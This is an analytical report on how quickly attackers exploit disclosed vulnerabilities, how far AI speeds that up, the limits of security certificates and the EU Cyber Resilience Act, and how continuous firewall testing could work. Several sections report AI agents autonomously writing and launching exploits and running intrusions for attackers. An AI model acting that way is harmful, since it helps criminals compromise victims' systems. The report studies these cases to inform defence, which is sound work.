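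The second row has almost as many flaws for half of 2026 as for all of 2025, so attackers nearly doubled the rate at which they started exploiting flaws in the month after publication. The number of CVEs grew by 45 percent over the previous six months, which is probably not enough to explain the increase. Among flaws that attackers had not exploited by publication day, the share they exploited within a month rose from 13 percent to 20 percent. The window for n-days does seem to be shrinking, though this is based on only 75 cases and one half-year.

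Garrity concludes from the same data that early exploitation is holding steady. He groups flaws by publication date and finds that attackers exploited roughly 200 within 31 days in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The earlier figures presumably also cover half-years, since the table has 336 for the whole of 2025. But his total combines zero-days, which became rarer, with quickly exploited n-days, which became more common, and it may rise as more evidence comes in. The steady total matters to anyone deciding what to patch, though, because they must still pick out about eight urgent flaws a week from a much longer list.

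Google's numbers show the same trend as the second row. It saw an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. If its totals for exploited vulnerabilities include these, the remaining n-days rose from about three a month to between six and seven. Google's researchers, in a report Greig quotes, attribute the growth to quick use of high-risk flaws rather than a flood of zero-days. This may understate the role of zero-days, which account for about three of the seven extra vulnerabilities a month.

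Mandiant's average could go back up in its next report, even if attackers exploited n-days faster than ever. Zero-days count as negative values in that average, so a smaller share of them would raise it, and their share of exploited flaws has fallen in both Google's data and VulnCheck's.

All of these series depend on who collects the data. For the first half of 2026, CISA listed 82 exploited flaws, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) listed 239, and VulnCheck listed 495. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 of its 495 on real, vulnerable machines that it runs as decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Rapid7's count of newly disclosed, serious flaws that attackers exploited rose from 7 in 2022 to 146 in 2025. Better records are a more plausible explanation for that rise than attackers becoming 20 times as active in three years. If the records are still improving,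 some of the apparent speed in 2026 comes from faster reporting.

### What attackers have done with AI

Talos's most detailed evidence about AI comes from UAT-10147, the group that left its server exposed. In August, Talos's *UAT-10147* described the group as moving from scripts written with AI help towards partly autonomous operations, in which AI also troubleshoots and checks whether an exploit works. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) then examined the server's files in detail. The group's target lists included 20,427 systems of high interest to it.

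Chen's team found strong signs of AI authorship in 209 of the 6,360 files, about 3 percent. The authorship of the rest was unclear. The team used language models in its analysis to reduce about 15 gigabytes of material to an amount people could check. The models were good at summarising scripts and matching them with the logs. Judgements about who or what had written a file were more prone to error and needed much more human review, so 209 is a rough number.

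Talos has described the results in two ways. Burton called the AI-assisted work on chosen n-days "highly effective". Chen says the case shows the limits of AI-assisted attacks, and that evidence of successful break-ins was more limited than evidence of scanning. The logs seem to support Chen's view. According to ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026), one exploit worked on 24 of 13,028 servers, or about one in 540, and another worked on 18.

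An attacker can accept such low odds when each attempt costs almost nothing. The group had also picked reliable flaws in widely used web software, and that choice may be as good an explanation as the AI for why these n-days brought in more than the mass scanning.

The case also has little bearing on the window. The flaws that worked already had patches, and two of them have CVE numbers from 2024. UAT-10147 relied on owners not having patched, so it would have had much the same opportunity if its scripts had taken a month longer to write. The models probably helped the group try a wider variety of software at once.

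A report that Google published in November comes closer to Liles's claim. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) says that an AI framework wrote exploits for patched flaws and launched them in real attacks with no human involved. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) adds that attackers are using groups of agents to get through the stages of an intrusion more quickly. An n-day's window lasts until somebody turns the public information into a working exploit, and an agent that can do this alone does not have to wait for a human expert. The case shows that agents can write and launch exploits on their own, but a single framework cannot have changed the averages much.

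AI agents also save attackers time after the break-in. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, described an intrusion in which the attacker left tactical decisions to agents that watched the results and changed their plans in real time. The attack needed no new zero-day, and the agents left behind an 80-page audit of the victim's security on the attacker's instructions. An attack like this gives defenders less time to respond, which is relevant to Liles's wish to measure containment, but it doesn't shorten the exploitation window.

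Attacks can also become much faster without AI. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the change to better cooperation, since the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

### Flaws that AI found

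Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is the usual example of what AI can do with vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could secure their software. Dontje lists Mythos among the models behind the surge in Microsoft's numbers.

The effect on the window depends on whether attackers can use such models to write exploits. Few attackers can have had access to a model like Mythos in the first half of 2026, so VulnCheck's figures for those months are little evidence of what happens once more of them do. Garrity also leaves open whether exploitation will increase as these models become more widely available.

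So far, though, he thinks people have overhyped the subject. Anthropic announced 23,019 findings from Glasswing, but he could trace only 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited just one of those. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's record keeping, because its public ledger has not grown since it launched in May, but it is a poor measure of danger. Attackers cannot read about unpublished flaws, and if a defensive programme fixes flaws before attackers get to them, few of its findings will ever be used in attacks.

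Garrity also collected 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which he says closely matches the 1.4 percent rate for all vulnerabilities. The two rates are not really comparable, because he calculated the second by dividing all the flaws that attackers first exploited during a six-month period, including very old ones, by the number of CVEs published in that period. Counting only flaws less than a year old brings that rate below 1 percent. Since the AI-found flaws are presumably mostly recent, attackers may exploit them slightly more often than other new flaws, though 14 cases are too few to be sure.

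Vulnerabilities found by AI might be exploited faster because they are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thinks AI found would allow this, compared with 26 percent of the others. The researchers attribute the difference largely to people's tendency to ask AI agents to examine important infrastructure. They also warn that many AI discoveries are missing from public records, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws without requesting an entry.

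Google's preferred example is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more were within seven. That is fast, and Markovic's report cites the case as evidence of AI's effect on exploitation. But the only proven use of AI here was by the researchers who found and reported the flaw. The six groups may have written their exploits with AI models or by hand, as attackers did for years with serious flaws. It is also unclear whether they would ever have found this flaw themselves. If not, AI did contribute to the attacks, by finding a flaw that defenders then disclosed.

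### Is AI the reason?

The long decline in Mandiant's average began too early for AI to be its main cause. The average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023, when language models were still poor at writing exploits. Whatever drove the earlier decline, such as better tools and more professional criminals, may well have continued since.

Kutscher says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Verizon reaches a similar view in its annual study of breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). It includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026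 DBIR* (2026).

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, Verizon found that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20 percent a year earlier. For the first time, this was the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords. Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to slow patching than to AI. The average time to patch had grown by almost two weeks, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). If customers take longer to install fixes, attackers will succeed more often even if their exploits and speed stay the same.

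Both studies are good evidence against blaming AI for what happened up to 2025, but they end before the spring of 2026, when Mythos appeared and the surge in discoveries began. Verizon's researchers expect newer models to make matters worse.

The main evidence for 2026 is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Its summary presents AI as measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Google is more careful about the mechanism. It says it is "possible" that n-days (vulnerabilities already disclosed) account for so much of the growth in exploitation because attackers find it easier or more efficient to have AI analyse patches and announcements. The study measured the growth, not its cause. Attackers exploited 75 vulnerabilities that Google rates as high risk in eight months of 2026, compared with 28 in all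 of 2025. AI is a good candidate for the cause, especially now that Google has found a framework that uses AI for exactly this analysis, but the growth would look the same if attackers simply had more useful flaws to choose from.

Google Cloud forecasts that AI will let attackers of every skill level develop exploits and will shorten attacks considerably. After Google's threat group traced a zero-day exploit to AI, its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said there were "probably many more out there", according to Glitchwire's *Google detects first AI-generated zero-day exploit in the wild*. He may be right, but this is a guess about cases that nobody has found.

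More servers like UAT-10147's would probably provide better evidence. Reliably dated files could show when a group began work on a newly disclosed flaw and when it first had a working exploit. With such records from a few dozen groups, some using AI models and some not, researchers could compare how long each group took. They would still have to account for skill, because the groups that adopt good models early may already have been faster.

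The evidence for Liles's premise is therefore uneven. Attackers do seem to have become faster at exploiting n-days in 2026, but the available data series don't establish how much faster. AI plausibly helped, though nobody has shown how much. A buyer who only wants to know whether last year's test result is out of date can ignore the cause, but it matters more to anyone planning a testing programme for the next five years. If AI is responsible, the window before exploitation should keep shrinking as models improve, whereas a change caused by slow patching or better-organised criminals might level off.

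### Attacks on the security products themselves

In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, security tools were among the kinds of software that attackers exploited fastest. Examples include Microsoft Defender, Trend Micro's Apex One and two Fortinet products. Garrity thinks this is probably because companies install such tools widely and give them extensive access to their systems, so a flaw in one is worth an attacker's immediate attention. In Google's count, 14 percent of the vulnerabilities exploited between January and August were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network.

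A third of VulnCheck's exploited flaws are in website software, many of them in small WordPress add-ons, which skews the overall figures. The 80-day median is therefore a poor guide to how long the owner of a firewall has, and the owner probably has less than 80 days.

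## How long does a test result or certificate stay valid?

Last quarter's test may no longer describe a firewall accurately, because the vendor, the customer, attackers and people who look for flaws can each make the result out of date. The owner needs to know whether the result still holds, since an attack may come in less than 80 days.

Vendors release new versions of their software every few weeks or months, and new detection rules far more often. An old result can therefore understate a product's current performance as well as overstate it. For example, Palo Alto Networks' poor firewall score no longer applied to customers who had installed the corrected version.

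The 2024 test of web filters showed how much minor changes to settings can matter. A customer who loosens a setting, perhaps to stop complaints about blocked files, can invalidate a good result within hours, and nobody outside the company will know.

A block rate can also fall while the product and its settings stay the same, because it only measures performance against the attacks the lab chose. Cisco's firewall did much better against old exploits than against recent ones, and a lab that kept using its old samples would have missed the difference.

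A newly found flaw can undermine trust in a product even when the product hasn't changed. The login bypass in Cisco's firewall management software existed before Cisco disclosed it on 4 March 2026. Someone who trusted the software in February may have had good reasons, given the evidence at the time, but those reasons were no longer good enough after the disclosure.

Researchers can't easily measure how quickly block rates go out of date, because labs change their samples and methods between rounds. Certificates provide better data because they are dated, name specific product versions and go back about 25 years, so researchers can compare them with the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

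### What a certificate promises

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the vendor first writes a document called the Security Target, which defines the scope of the evaluation and lists the security requirements the product should meet. The vendor also collects evidence that the product meets them. An independent laboratory then checks the evidence against the Security Target, tests the product and looks for vulnerabilities. If the product passes, a national certification body issues the certificate.

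Vendors usually base the Security Target on a template for their type of product, but they still have a lot of influence over what the lab examines. One network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to its local network. The lab probably never tested the network interface, which is the part most buyers would worry about.

Each certificate also has an assurance level. A higher level means the vendor had to provide more evidence and the lab had to check it more thoroughly. It does not mean the product has more security features or can withstand a given share of attacks.

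FIPS 140 is an American government standard that covers only cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles the keys. It has four security levels. A firewall might contain a module with a valid FIPS 140 certificate and still have a login page that anyone can bypass, because the login page is outside the module.

Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, explained the limits of both certificates to Zorz (2026) in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. A Common Criteria certificate means an accredited lab evaluated one product, in one configuration, against the vendor's written claims. Bakhtina thinks a purchasing manager could easily spend over an hour finding the version, configuration and exclusions in a document of up to about 100 pages. Even then, the manager would not know what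 people had found or changed since the evaluation.

### Six in ten

Bakhtina also said her team's research found that about six in ten of the vulnerabilities it matched to certified products, excluding smartcards, became public after the certification date. The details are in *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which covered all 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates on the standard's official website.

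The team had to work out which vulnerabilities affected which products, which is hard to do from the certificates. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the affected vendor, product and version for each vulnerability in a standard format. The team's program compared these entries with the certificates' titles and counted a match if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. Two authors then checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 percent were correct.

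The program linked vulnerabilities to 88 active and 274 archived certificates, or about 7 percent of the total. It found an entry in the database's product list for only 684 certificates, so it couldn't link the other 87 percent to any vulnerability. Slightly more than half of the 684 had at least one, but products often get an entry because somebody has reported a flaw in them, which inflates this share. The true share is probably between the two figures.

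The team excluded smartcards because their makers rarely report flaws to the public catalogue. It found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, affecting 23 certificates.

For the other products, 41 percent of the vulnerabilities were public before certification and 59 percent became public afterwards. The team also reports that 40 percent appeared while the certificate was valid. If the 59 and 40 percent figures have the same base, about 19 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the certificate had ended.

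The 59 percent depends mostly on when products were certified, so it is not a failure rate. Suppose researchers find four flaws a year in a product for five years, and the vendor gets it certified after two. Eight flaws come before the certificate and twelve after it, so 60 percent come after. If researchers found 40 flaws a year instead, the share would still be 60 percent. Because the share doesn't depend on how many flaws a product has, we can't use it to judge whether certification works.

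To find that out, researchers would need to compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. The study finds that certified products suffer from much the same types of programming error as open-source projects, but it does not compare how many errors they have.

The study also compares certificates with one another. For six of the nine requirements examined, including independent testing and vulnerability assessment, products certified to stricter requirements had less severe vulnerabilities. The correlations were between −0.24 and −0.35, where −1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. The authors call this strong, which seems overstated. Stricter requirements had almost no relationship with the number of vulnerabilities. Vendors may also seek the higher levels for simpler products that would have had milder flaws anyway, so this is only modest evidence that thorough evaluation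 helps.

The 41 percent is not necessarily a worse sign, even though a lab could have checked for flaws that were already public. A vendor may have patched those flaws in the certified version without changing the main version number, which is all the program compares. The flaws may also be in a part of the product that the evaluation did not cover. The public documents often leave both points unclear.

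### When the product changes after certification

A certificate covers a fixed version of a product. When the vendor releases a patch, customers have to choose between installing software that labs may not have evaluated and keeping a certified version that still has the flaw.

Common Criteria lets a vendor make minor changes to a certified product through a "maintenance update" without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky's team read 25 such updates for products in which a vulnerability had appeared after certification. One update came three years after the original certificate and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Several others treated the flaw as outside the evaluation's scope and gave the reasons in a report that the public cannot read.

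Vendors also don't seem to withdraw certificates when serious flaws appear. The team found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, and only two had a known vulnerability. Knowing that a certificate is still active therefore gives a buyer little evidence that the product is still safe.

A single flaw can undermine many certificates at once, because products share components. In 2017 researchers found that a code library on chips made by Infineon generated weak encryption keys. In June, EU governments received a memo naming two affected products. Estonia's electronic identity cards used the same library on a different certified chip, so the Estonian government did not learn of the problem until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

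Searching the official certification website for the library's version number returns 32 certificates. The team's program linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that refer to those 16. Some of these references may be incidental, but the owners of all those products had a reason to check.

### Would more frequent tests help?

A simple model with made-up schedules illustrates how the frequency of testing interacts with the exploitation window. Suppose a lab tests a product every *T* days. A flaw becomes public at a random point between two tests, and attackers first use it *w* days later. After each test, it takes *r* days for the customer to get the result and act on it.

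The wait from disclosure to the next test is equally likely to be any length from zero to *T* days. The result comes in time only if the wait plus *r* is no longer than *w*, so the wait can be at most *w* − *r* days. This gives

chance that a test comes in time = max(0, *w* − *r*) / *T*, capped at 1

| Time between tests (*T*) | Days to act (*r*) | Chance with a 60-day window | Chance with a 5-day window |
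|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 0 | 16% | 1.4% |
| 91 days | 0 | 66% | 5.5% |
| 30 days | 0 | 100% | 17% |
| 7 days | 0 | 100% | 71% |
| 7 days | 2 | 100% | 43% |
| 1 day | 2 | 100% | 100% |

If attackers typically take two months, a monthly test is frequent enough, and testing every day adds nothing. If they take five days, a monthly test will usually come too late.

The delay after a test can matter more than how often the lab tests. With a 60-day window, a seven-week delay like the one at SE Labs cuts the chance for a quarterly test from 66 percent to 12 percent. If a lab with this delay tested monthly, the chance would rise to 37 percent. If it kept testing quarterly but customers received the results and acted on them within a week of the test, the chance would be 58 percent. With a five-day window, a seven-week delay makes even daily tests useless.

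The lab also needs an exploit to test with. VulnCheck took up to 16 days to build one for Cisco's login bypass, and attackers took at least 150 days. A yearly test using VulnCheck's exploit would therefore have had about a 37 percent chance of coming in time, and a monthly test would certainly have come in time. A lab that needs 16 days to prepare will always be too late for a flaw that attackers exploit within five days.

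The model overstates the usefulness of frequent testing because a timely result helps only if it changes what somebody does. Customers who install the patch on the first day have little use for a test of whether their firewall blocks the exploit. The test matters more to customers who cannot patch yet and rely on another product for protection, or who need to know whether the patch works.

For zero-days, *w* is zero or negative, so the chance is zero however often a lab tests. The lab can only measure how well a product detects and contains intruders in general. Those results probably stay valid for longer, because whichever flaw intruders use to get in, they then have to do much the same things, such as stealing passwords and moving to other machines.

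### What European law will require

The European Union will soon require outside assessment of some security products. Its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for nearly all software and hardware that connects to a device or network. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but the rules are stricter for "important" and "critical" products, which include many security products.

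| Class | Security products it includes | Who assesses them |
|---|---|---|
| Important, class I | Antivirus software, password managers, virtual private networks, identity management, network management, and systems that collect security alerts | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards, specifications or certification schemes; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, and systems that detect or prevent intrusions | Always an outside body |
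| Critical | Smartcards, and certain hardware for protecting encryption keys | Always an outside body; the Commission can make certification compulsory |

As an exception, manufacturers of free and open-source products in the two "important" classes can do the assessment themselves if they publish the technical documentation.

For now, makers of class I products have few standards to apply. The first European standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers who apply a standard are presumed to comply only after the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. Without suitable standards or one of the alternatives, an antivirus company will need an outside assessor, as a firewall company does.

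The classes could produce odd results. Cisco's firewalls belong in class II, but the software that manages them, which had the login bypass, might count as network management and fall into class I. The Act covers cloud services only if a product needs them to perform its functions and its manufacturer is responsible for them, so a web-filtering service that runs entirely in the cloud may fall outside the Act and under a separate EU directive.

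The requirements take effect in stages:

- 11 June 2026: the rules for appointing outside assessment bodies;
- 11 September 2026: the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents;
- 11 December 2027: everything else, including the security requirements and the assessments.

Manufacturers must already report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

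The reports go to national incident response teams and ENISA through a single online platform. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live by 14 September. The duty also covers products that were on sale before December 2027. Cisco announced the attacks on its management software two days before the duty began, and had learned of them the previous month. A manufacturer that learned of such attacks today would have to warn the authorities within a day.

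Outside testers may not hear about the flaw that quickly. Manufacturers must tell affected users as well as the authorities, but the law sets no deadline in hours for telling users. ENISA adds a vulnerability to its public database only with the manufacturer's agreement and once a fix or other remedy is available. The authorities may therefore know for some time about an attack that a testing lab would want to reproduce but has not heard of.

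### Which updates need a new assessment?

Under the main European test, an assessment still applies unless the manufacturer has made a "substantial modification", which is a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. A patch that only reduces risk does not normally count, even if it changes how some functions work. A new feature may count if it changes what the product does and gives attackers more to target, even if it ships in the same update as a security fix.

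After a substantial modification, the manufacturer has to check the product's compliance again and, where the rules require it, get a new assessment. Under the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, the modified product counts as newly placed on the market, according to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. If a different company makes the change and sells the product, that company takes on the manufacturer's duties. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements until someone substantially modifies them after that date, so an old firewall could stay exempt for years if its maker released only patches.

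The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. Vendors had worried that ordinary patches would lead to new assessments, and an industry coalition said the final text reduces that risk, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026). Reducing it seems sensible, since vendors would release fewer patches if they had to pay for an assessment after each one. It also means that the law defines an unchanged product quite differently from how a tester would. A firewall that receives new detection rules every day presumably remains the same product in law, although its block rate could change each week.

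The Act provides for some checking between assessments. If a manufacturer uses the procedure called type examination, an outside body inspects the design, tests samples and issues a certificate. The manufacturer must then report any change that might affect compliance, and the outside body must approve it. That body must also follow developments in security, decide whether they call the certificate into question, and audit how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. The Act requires these audits to be "periodic" but does not specify their frequency.

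These assessments check whether the security product is itself secure, which the public tests described earlier mostly don't. Manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must use secure default settings, test their products regularly and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. None of the requirements sets a minimum share of attacks that a firewall has to block. Buyers may not learn much from the type examination, because the outside body can release its report only if the manufacturer agrees.

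## How would continuous independent testing work?

Liles's post lists three things to measure but gives no procedure. The procedure below is therefore a reconstruction from those aims and existing practice, and Talos's own model may differ.

In this version, a lab keeps copies of a product running all the time and goes through six steps whenever something changes:

1. An event triggers a test. It might be a software update, a new exploit, or a vendor's announcement that it has fixed a flaw.
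2. The lab brings its copies into line with what customers run, including their settings.
3. It attacks them.
4. It sends the vendor any attack that worked, with enough detail for the vendor's engineers to repeat it.
5. Once the vendor has a fix, the lab runs the same attacks again, along with some new ones.
6. It publishes a result with the date, the exact version and the settings. The result stands until the next trigger.

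Labs already do most of what continuous testing would involve. The main difference is that tests would start in response to events rather than on a fixed schedule.

Some email security products are already tested continuously. Virus Bulletin, a testing organisation, sends streams of wanted, unwanted and malicious messages through email filters. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, describe this as part of a "continuously running" set of tests. Email suits the approach because new attacks arrive every day without testers having to write them. But Virus Bulletin reports the results only once a quarter, so the evidence available to buyers can still be old. The report for the third quarter of 2026 covers 11 products. About as many again were tested privately, and buyers have no published results for those.

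### Too many triggers

A lab that ran a test for every new vulnerability would never catch up. Dontje counted 1,415 in Microsoft's October release, which is about 46 a day from one vendor. Most of those tests would also be wasted, because attackers use so few of the flaws.

The lists of known exploited vulnerabilities are much shorter. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added about 19 a week and CISA about three. A lab could keep up with either list, but a flaw is listed only after attackers have exploited it. A working exploit, whether published by someone else or built by the lab, is an earlier signal. A reasonable rule might be to test at once when an exploit works against the security product itself or software it is supposed to protect, and to leave everything else for a routine round.

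Updates need a different rule because some vendors send out new detection rules every day. For a small update, the lab could rerun a short set of attacks that the product used to stop, which programmers call a regression test. Firewalls seem to need such tests. In *When Firewalls Fail Gracefully*, NSS Labs describes resistance to disguised attacks as cyclical. Vendors work hard to handle these attacks, but later engineering teams give the code less attention, or a complex new feature breaks it. NSS Labs has been finding such failures since 2007.

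The idea of testing defences continuously is not new either. The analyst firm Securosis (2013) urged companies to run an ongoing programme of tests on their own defences. It thought they could probably test network and security equipment less often, because that equipment changed so little. The hardware may still change little, but the software and rules running on it change more often.

### One flaw, hour by hour

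Suppose a firewall has a login page for employees who work from home. In version 8.2.0, an outsider can take control of the firewall by sending this page a malformed request. The product, the flaw and the times are invented.

| Time since disclosure | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | The vendor announces the flaw and releases version 8.2.1, which triggers a test. |
| 3 hours | The lab has 8.2.0 and 8.2.1 running, each with default and with recommended settings. |
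| 54 hours | The lab has an exploit that takes over 8.2.0. It fails against 8.2.1, but three of 20 variants succeed, because they reach the same faulty code through a web address that the patch overlooked. |
| 56 hours | The lab sends the vendor the three variants and recordings of the attacks. |
| 128 hours | The vendor releases 8.2.2. |
| 134 hours | The lab finishes its retest. The 20 variants and ten new ones all fail, and ordinary logins still work. |
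| 136 hours | The lab publishes a dated result for 8.2.2. |
| Day 20 | Criminals start using another variant. The lab tries it on 8.2.2 within four hours, finds that it fails, and renews the date on the result. |
| Day 41 | Version 8.3 arrives with a redesigned login page, and two of the old variants work again. The lab reports this to the vendor and the cycle restarts. |

The first pass takes 136 hours, a little under six days. The vendor spends 72 of them on the second patch and the lab spends 51 on the exploit, which leaves 13 for everything else. Faster test equipment would save very little time. AI agents could save more by helping the lab write the exploit, just as they help attackers write exploits. Even 51 hours may be optimistic, since VulnCheck took up to 16 days to build an exploit for Cisco's login bypass.

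From hour 56 to hour 128, the lab and the vendor know that the patch is incomplete, but the customers who installed it do not. Publishing the three variants would let attackers copy them, while staying silent would mean customers leave the login page open. A short notice saying that 8.2.1 does not fully fix the flaw, with advice to switch the page off, would let customers protect themselves, though it would also tell attackers that a flaw remains. That risk seems worth taking when customers have a workaround, but without one the notice would mostly help attackers. If attackers need only five days to exploit the flaw, the full result at hour 136 comes too late, and the early notice is the only useful thing the lab can publish.

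Poireault reports that SE Labs will disclose PIVOT's findings privately before publication, partly to help vendors find gaps in their products. The findings will be made public in January.

### The firewall retests of November 2025

The 2025 firewall comparison followed most of this cycle. On 5 November, CyberRatings.org published the results, including the failures of Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks against disguised exploits. Both vendors issued updates and asked for retests. On 25 November, *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results* (2025) reported that both ratings had risen from "Caution" to "Recommended".

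| | Fortinet | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor changed | Detection rules, from version 7.01154 to 7.01165 | Operating system, from version 11.2.8 to 11.2.10 |
| Resistance to exploit evasions | 60% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| Overall effectiveness | 79.24% → 99.24% | 46.37% → 96.07% |

The two companies passed a retest 20 days after the bad publicity, which is quick, but the original results took longer to publish. The lab ran its tests in the third quarter, which ended on 30 September, so at least 36 days passed between the last test and the announcement. The trade site SDxCentral dated the original tests to the start of November, but that was when the results came out. Labs often show vendors their results in advance, so the two companies may have had more than 20 days to work on the fixes, but their customers had no advance warning.

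*When Firewalls Fail Gracefully* argues that this kind of responsiveness deserves as much attention as test scores. That is generous to the vendors. Quick repairs help, but these were well-known evasions that worked against widely used firewalls, and the vendors fixed them after an outside lab found them. Customers can't count on a lab finding the next one before an attacker does.

The Palo Alto Networks software that passed was also a pre-release version, which customers had to request from the company. NSS Labs accepts such versions if the vendor plans to release them to everyone within 90 days. This gives vendors a reason to submit fixes early, but a product can pass weeks before most customers can install the version tested. A result therefore needs to include both the test date and the date the fix became generally available.

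The lab retested with the same method and the same collection of attacks, so the old and new scores are comparable, but the vendors also had a good idea of what would be tested. Apart from the evasion results, the new scores add little information. Fortinet's score is exactly what the lab's formula gives with the old block rates and perfect resistance to evasions. Palo Alto Networks' score is about a hundredth of a point higher than the same calculation gives, roughly the effect of blocking one more exploit out of 3,326. The announcement gives no new figures for false positives, which a stricter rule can easily increase.

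Cisco's firewall had also received a "Caution" rating, but the lab did not announce a retest of it in November and does not seem to have announced one since. Step five of the cycle depends on the vendor producing a fix and wanting it checked. A continuous programme could buy each new version and test it whether or not the vendor asked.

Meanwhile, Cisco was advertising a perfect protection score from SE Labs, which had named Cisco's firewall the best of 2025 for large companies. The two results don't contradict each other, because NSS Labs tested a Firepower 2130 with thousands of separate samples, while SE Labs tested a Secure Firewall 4225 with attacks imitating groups such as Scattered Spider. The SE Labs score is therefore little reassurance to a customer who owns a Firepower 2130.

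### Whose settings?

Even for the right model, a test result may be of little use to a customer whose firewall has different settings. Default settings are the obvious choice for a test because every customer starts with them, but they can leave important protections off. According to *CyberRatings.org Announces Enterprise Firewall Test Results* (2024), firewalls do not decrypt traffic by default, so they can't inspect attacks that arrive over an encrypted web connection. Customers who chose a vendor's high-security configuration got protection against evasions automatically, but those who chose another configuration might have had to switch it on themselves.

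A firewall can miss most attacks if it doesn't decrypt traffic. Suppose it blocks 99 percent of the attacks it can read, and 80 percent of attacks arrive encrypted, which was CyberRatings.org's rough figure for all web traffic. With decryption off, the firewall blocks 99 percent of the remaining fifth, or about 20 percent of all attacks. NSS Labs puts the encrypted share of web traffic above 95 percent, and at that level the firewall would block only about 5 percent. Real firewalls would do somewhat better, because they can still block connections to addresses with a bad reputation.

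Vendors have long objected to results like these. In an early round, NSS Labs reported that five of six firewalls leaked traffic with their default settings. iTnews' *Cisco sends NSS Labs another firewall* reports that, after investigating for several months, Cisco said the lab had wrongly listed its product as vulnerable to one of the attacks. Cisco then sent the lab another firewall and challenged it to repeat the result. A continuous programme could not wait months to settle each such dispute, so it would have to record the settings and traffic of every attack from the start.

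The vendor's recommended settings can mislead in the opposite direction, because customers have reasons not to use them. Decryption, for example, slows a firewall down. In the 2025 comparison, the Cisco and Palo Alto Networks products kept about 70 percent of their performance when handling encrypted traffic, while Juniper's and Versa's kept 80 to 90 percent. A company that bought a firewall with little spare capacity may well leave decryption off or exempt its busiest applications.

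No lab can try every combination. Five features that can be on or off already give 32 combinations, and three supported software versions bring the total to 96. A handful of configurations would cover much of what matters:

- the product as it ships;
- the vendor's recommended settings;
- a common compromise, such as the recommended settings with decryption off for some applications;
- the oldest version the vendor still supports;
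- a system that has been running for months, tested before and after a restart.

The last one covers cases like Cisco's login bypass. The hard part is finding out which compromises are common. Vendors presumably know most about this, from support calls and from the data their products send back, but they have an interest in the answer. A lab could check their account against a survey of customers, or ask customers for copies of their settings with the private details removed.

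The lab should then publish a separate result for each configuration. Suppose 70 percent of customers use the recommended settings, which block 99 percent of attacks, and 30 percent keep the defaults, which block 20 percent. The weighted average is about 75 percent, which doesn't describe any customer's firewall.

### Does the fix work?

A "fix" here can be a patch or a detection rule (also called a signature). A signature leaves the flaw in place and only blocks attempts to exploit it. Customers often need the signature first because they have to test a patch and wait for a suitable time to install it on an important system. NSS Labs' *When AI Finds Every Bug* argues that firewalls will have to protect unpatched systems more often as AI finds more flaws, and that adding a signature does not by itself prove that the signature stops the attack.

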